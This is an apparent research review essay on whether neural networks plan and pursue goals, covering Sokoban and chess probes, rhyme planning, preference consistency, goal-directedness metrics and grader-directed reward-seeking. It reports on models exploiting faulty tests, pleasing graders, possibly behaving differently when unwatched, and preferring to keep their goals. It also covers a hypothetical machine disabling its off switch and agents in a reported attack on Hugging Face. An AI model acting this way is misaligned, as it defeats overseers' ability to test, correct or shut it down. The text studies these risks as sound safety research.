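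In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the policy wasn't maximising the network's estimate of success. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that learned preferences for safe play had overridden the look-ahead.

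A good plan inside a network may have little effect on the network's behaviour, and the same could be true of a harmful plan. But a network may also have an ability that researchers never see in its behaviour, and a small internal change may make that ability appear.

### Plans in a puzzle game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning on boards with four boxes. Nobody gave the agent a world model or a search procedure, but its design lets it run its internal calculations three times before each move and carry information forward to the next.

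The researchers could use probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a short route that was blocked and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, which is consistent with the agent using the time to improve its plan.

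For the causal test, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned, then counted how often it solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size in random directions.

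| Layer changed | Agent's route: planned change | Agent's route: random change | Box's route: planned change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The planned changes worked far more often, so the agent was using these representations to choose its moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because most of that evidence is examples of the agent revising them.

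*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how another agent of the same design builds and revises its plans. The agent has 96 internal channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board, and the researchers found that 59 of them, the path channels, store future moves. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, to match the number of other channels, lowered it by 41.3%.

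The network extends a route one square at a time. When the route reaches a wall, the network produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to change the network, multiplying by 1.4 the strength of the connections that extend routes. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 level.

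Researchers who studied a Sokoban-playing agent conclude that agents with a learned internal search exist, and that this agent's internal values differ from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values the agent stores along a route don't reflect the route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is an example of a system trained on one measure but relying on another.

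### Rhymes planned before the line begins

Language models write one token at a time, so a rhyming couplet is a useful test of whether they plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the second line. It then wrote a line that led naturally to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

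This looks like planning because the effect extends to the whole line, whereas a model could also produce a rhyme by choosing it only at the last word. But Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

Later studies differ on how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which a model represents the coming rhyme early, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen-3 family. Changing the planned rhyme in the larger models changed the last word, but the words before it didn't necessarily fit the new rhyme any better.

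*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models. In all three, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing those activations changed the choice of rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with. So probes alone would have suggested planning in many models that weren't using the information at that position.

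### A useful key and a useless one

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model fetches something only when it is useful. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text maze that it could see in full, and told it to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time.

In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the steps that weren't on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. In a third version, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without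 a key.

Only the first of the three results fits the idea of an instrumental goal, because a system that valued the key purely as a means would have no reason to go towards a useless one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was partly repeating a habit from its training data. A similar habit could matter for shutdown, because a model that had learned to keep going might do so even when this no longer served its task.

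They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze. The maps were about 75% accurate before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% accurate afterwards. The maps showed roughly where the model and the goal were but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong steps were right according to its map. Many of its errors may therefore reflect a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

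Other probes were used to predict the model's coming steps. The best one predicted the next step correctly 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it. Longer plans were much harder to predict. The best probe got all of the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because the steps of a sensible path aren't random.

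The causal evidence is weak. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed which step the model chose only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The study therefore shows that the model contains a rough map and some information about later steps, but not that these particular representations guide it.

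### Plans and lasting objectives

The chess and Sokoban studies provide good evidence that a network can plan without anyone programming it to. The rhyme studies provide some evidence that language models also plan, at least over a single line. But a system can plan without having a lasting objective, meaning one it keeps pursuing when its task or instructions change.

Leela's network calculates afresh for every position. The Sokoban agent carries its plan from one move to the next, but only within a level. Its way of putting boxes on targets is built into its connections and stays the same across levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues can reasonably call it a mesa-optimiser. However, it can only choose among moves on a board, so, like a chess program, it cannot make plans about its off switch.

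The language models got their goals from the text they were given. GPT-OSS-20B headed for the goal square because the prompt told it to, and the experiment did not test whether it would keep trying to get there after the instructions changed. When Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's plan, the agent followed the new one, which shows that the plan controls its moves. To find a lasting objective, researchers would have to change the circumstances or the instructions and see whether a system's new plans still served the same goal.

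These studies don't show that such objectives are absent either. A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, such as the direction of a push or the sound of a rhyme. Nobody has an equally clear label for an objective that might affect a model's behaviour across thousands of tasks.

A system can resist being switched off just to finish its present task, even if it has no lasting objective. A lasting objective would matter more for harm that requires preparation, such as when a system behaves well throughout training to avoid being changed and acts differently afterwards. A system has a reason to do that only if its aims extend beyond training.

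## How consistently present models pursue goals

An expected-utility maximiser would rank outcomes consistently and act on that ranking, whatever mechanism produced its choices. Several research groups have tested how far language models do this, mostly on models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than the best current ones.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail are pursuing the wrong goal or are behaving in ways that serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times and split the average squared error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results spread around their own average. The two add up as

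error = bias² + variance,

and error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose a pump should deliver 100 litres. If it delivers 90 every time, its squared error is 100, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it delivers 90 and 110 equally often, its squared error is still 100, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. If it delivers 80 and 100 equally often, its squared bias and variance are both 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

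The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. For multiple-choice questions they used versions of the formula that apply to probabilities instead of litres, and the versions gave similar results.

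The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but didn't change the bias. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

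The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors became less consistent as model size increased, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate an optimiser that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict each step from the current position. The researchers then started each one from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps of its own. Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it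 reliably over many steps.

"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In the paper's example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What the measure leaves out

The forum user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a lack of ability is not the same as a wrong goal. A small transformer that stops short of the lowest point has a large bias, but it isn't aiming at some other point. The fall in bias therefore shows that larger transformers are more skilled, but it is little evidence of whether a very capable system would pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

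RobertM also pointed out that error-incoherence is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would score close to 1 despite almost never failing, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0. He added that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'.

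Error-incoherence also depends on the target against which error is measured. Suppose a satisficer picks at random between plan B, which leaves the tank 2 litres short, and plan C, which disables the off switch and leaves the tank 1 litre short. Its average squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The average shortfall is 1.5 litres, so the squared bias is 2.25, the variance is 0.25, and the error-incoherence is only 0.25/2.5 = 0.1. The score is low even though the machine's treatment of the switch could hardly be less consistent, because the error is measured only in litres.

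Question difficulty might explain the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency, since models reason for longer on harder questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still less consistent, although about equally accurate. Another critic replied that the questions themselves might produce this result, because a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can plausibly end at any of them. The correlation is solid, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency.

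Hägele and colleagues also argue that optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers have built them. Training isn't a random draw from all possible systems, and companies are putting considerable effort into models that can complete long tasks.

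One of the researchers accepted some of these criticisms in the discussion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said the team hadn't studied whether the errors *within* one attempt were consistent. That gap is important for the argument about shutdown, because an agent might pursue a different wrong goal in each attempt but stick to it until the attempt ended. Its error-incoherence would be high, yet in every attempt it could have a reason to keep itself running.

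The current summary by Hägele and colleagues is more cautious than the version RobertM criticised. They describe the relationship between capability and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the finding about longer tasks the most robust.

Their paper also contains a warning that fits the tank example well. It divides bias into two parts:

bias = bias from missing the training objective + bias from a badly specified training objective.

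As models become more capable, the variance and the first kind of bias may both shrink towards zero. Better performance on the training objective doesn't remove the second kind, which comes from a fault in the objective itself, so this bias would make up most of the remaining error. A planner whose cost function ignores the person at the switch would choose plan C more reliably as it improved. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their own tasks had no serious faults, so their results don't show how models behave when the objective is wrong.

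### Preferences between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences across many different matters, which repeated attempts at one task don't show. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a written list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

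They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more consistent the preferences are.

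Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better and were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility they assigned to individual Democratic candidates winning.

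These results support a weak form of the coherence argument, that more capable systems tend to have more consistent preferences even if no theorem requires it. But a consistent ranking need not reflect a goal. A model asked repeatedly which of two animals is heavier would also produce a mostly consistent ranking, and this would not be evidence that it wanted animals to be heavy.

Mazeika and colleagues addressed this partly by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility in just over 60% of cases. This suggests the rankings carry over to a different kind of question. But the models were still only answering questions, and they often didn't choose their top-ranked option.

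The format also makes it hard to detect the preferential gaps that Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on. A model without a preference must still answer "A" or "B". If it always picks the first option, swapping the order produces an even split, which looks like indifference. To tell a gap from indifference, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then preferred it.

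GPT-4o's answers implied some disturbing preferences, such as that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues inferred these preferences from many separate choices, and note that the model may deny them if asked directly.

The researchers scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, with no trend by size, while larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles the preference for keeping one's goals that Omohundro predicted, but the researchers say it doesn't show that the models actively resist change.

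### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model may prefer an outcome and still do little to bring it about. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to capture this. Much of the recent debate concerns the measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in saying a system has goals when this helps us predict what it does.

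In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it wants cheese, but is somewhat unreliable, can give each of its moves the right probability. The average logarithm of that probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

An observer who assumes the mouse moves at random gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

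A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. A float valve that opens whenever the cistern is low and shuts whenever it is full would also get the highest possible score, so a high score doesn't show that a system plans.

It also mixes goal-directedness with ability, since a mouse with a poor sense of smell would score badly however much it wanted cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

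(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18. If its towers average 17 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. One part was finding a block's height from measurements that were typically wrong by about 10%. Models could measure as often as they liked and average the results. They then had to use this ability in larger tasks, such as building two towers of nearly equal height. Some tasks also randomly changed the model's actions or interrupted it with Wikipedia excerpts.

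Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not fully use their abilities, even with at most five blocks. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. In the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, a model pursued its goal inefficiently in a different way, by fetching useless keys.

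This is evidence against treating those models as maximisers of the tasks people gave them. It is weaker evidence about newer models, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't test the reasoning models of the time systematically because these often made up the environment's replies. A higher score also isn't always better. As the researchers point out, many ethical principles require an agent not to pursue its goal by every means available, and an agent that stops when someone asks may finish with a lower score.

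Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that the observer chooses the goal applies to both measures. A model that stops measuring early looks weakly goal-directed if its goal is to build a tall tower, but it might be fully goal-directed if its goal is to build a fairly tall tower with little effort.

They also object that MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes a single agent, whose success doesn't depend on what other agents decide. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. The tank machine has a similar problem, because the person at the switch may react to what the machine does.

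Despite these objections, researchers can run more limited tests. They can change a model's beliefs about its situation and observe whether its behaviour changes, without first deciding what its ultimate goals are.

### Training models to please their grader

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's work during training or testing. A model whose goal is to help users and a model whose goal is to get high scores may behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

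Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to separate the influence of a grader's preferences from that of OpenAI leadership's preferences. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may detect that it is being tested. In one case, a model sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward this.

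The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
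|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that always did what it thought the grader wanted would have broken the promise every time in one case and never in the other, and the late version came fairly close to this. The researchers also used invented documents to teach models that a grader and some other party, such as users, preferred different styles of code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend varied from test to test. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the training increased the influence of the grader in particular, not of invented documents in general.

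Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit faulty tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results bear on Turner's argument that reward need not become a trained system's aim. The o3 versions grew more sensitive to the grader although nobody set out to teach them this. But Turner's definition requires a system to prefer reward without the task to the task without reward, while the researchers' broader definition also covers a model that pleases graders for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. A model may also aim at the grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so a high score doesn't show that it maximises one fixed utility everywhere.

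A reward-seeking model wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown. If it believed its grader rewarded stopping when told to, it would have a reason to stop. But this good behaviour would depend on that belief. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could pass safety tests because it expected a grader to be watching, then behave differently when it thought nobody was. Training it to behave better might teach it only what graders reward in the situations it is trained on.

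The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is some evidence against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

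*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simple mathematical model to explore when training favours reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Training in more environments increases the advantage of strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose developers can run 1,000 training attempts and divide them equally among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 100 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 environments, but only 10 chances if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere has 1,000 chances in both cases.

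In the post's model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Each time its initial probability falls tenfold, the variety required rises by a roughly constant factor.

However, carefully doing what the user asked can also work in many environments, wherever graders reward it. Training in varied environments therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns to do this or to seek reward. If graders often reward work that only looks correct, a model that tries to please them will score higher than one that tries to do the work properly, and training will favour the model that tries to please them.

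Most arguments about these pressures are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

LeCun thinks OpenAI's agents did what people had asked them to do in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported that he also called this and other recent incidents "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

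If LeCun is right, the system in the incident competently pursued an objective that left out something important, so the failure wasn't a hot mess. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of this kind to remain as models improve. LeCun's reading is therefore compatible with the worry about maximisers, since the tank machine also does what its cost function specifies when it disables the switch.

LeCun's remark doesn't show how the agents chose their actions. They could have looked like they were doing as they were asked whether they searched for a plan that would complete the task, followed habits from training, or did what they expected a grader to reward.

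His remedy is to limit what agents can reach. Better containment might well have prevented this attack, and it doesn't require a perfect objective. But a sandbox doesn't change what the objective rewards. If an agent finds a gap that would help with its task, the agent still has a reason to use it, and more capable agents will probably find more gaps.
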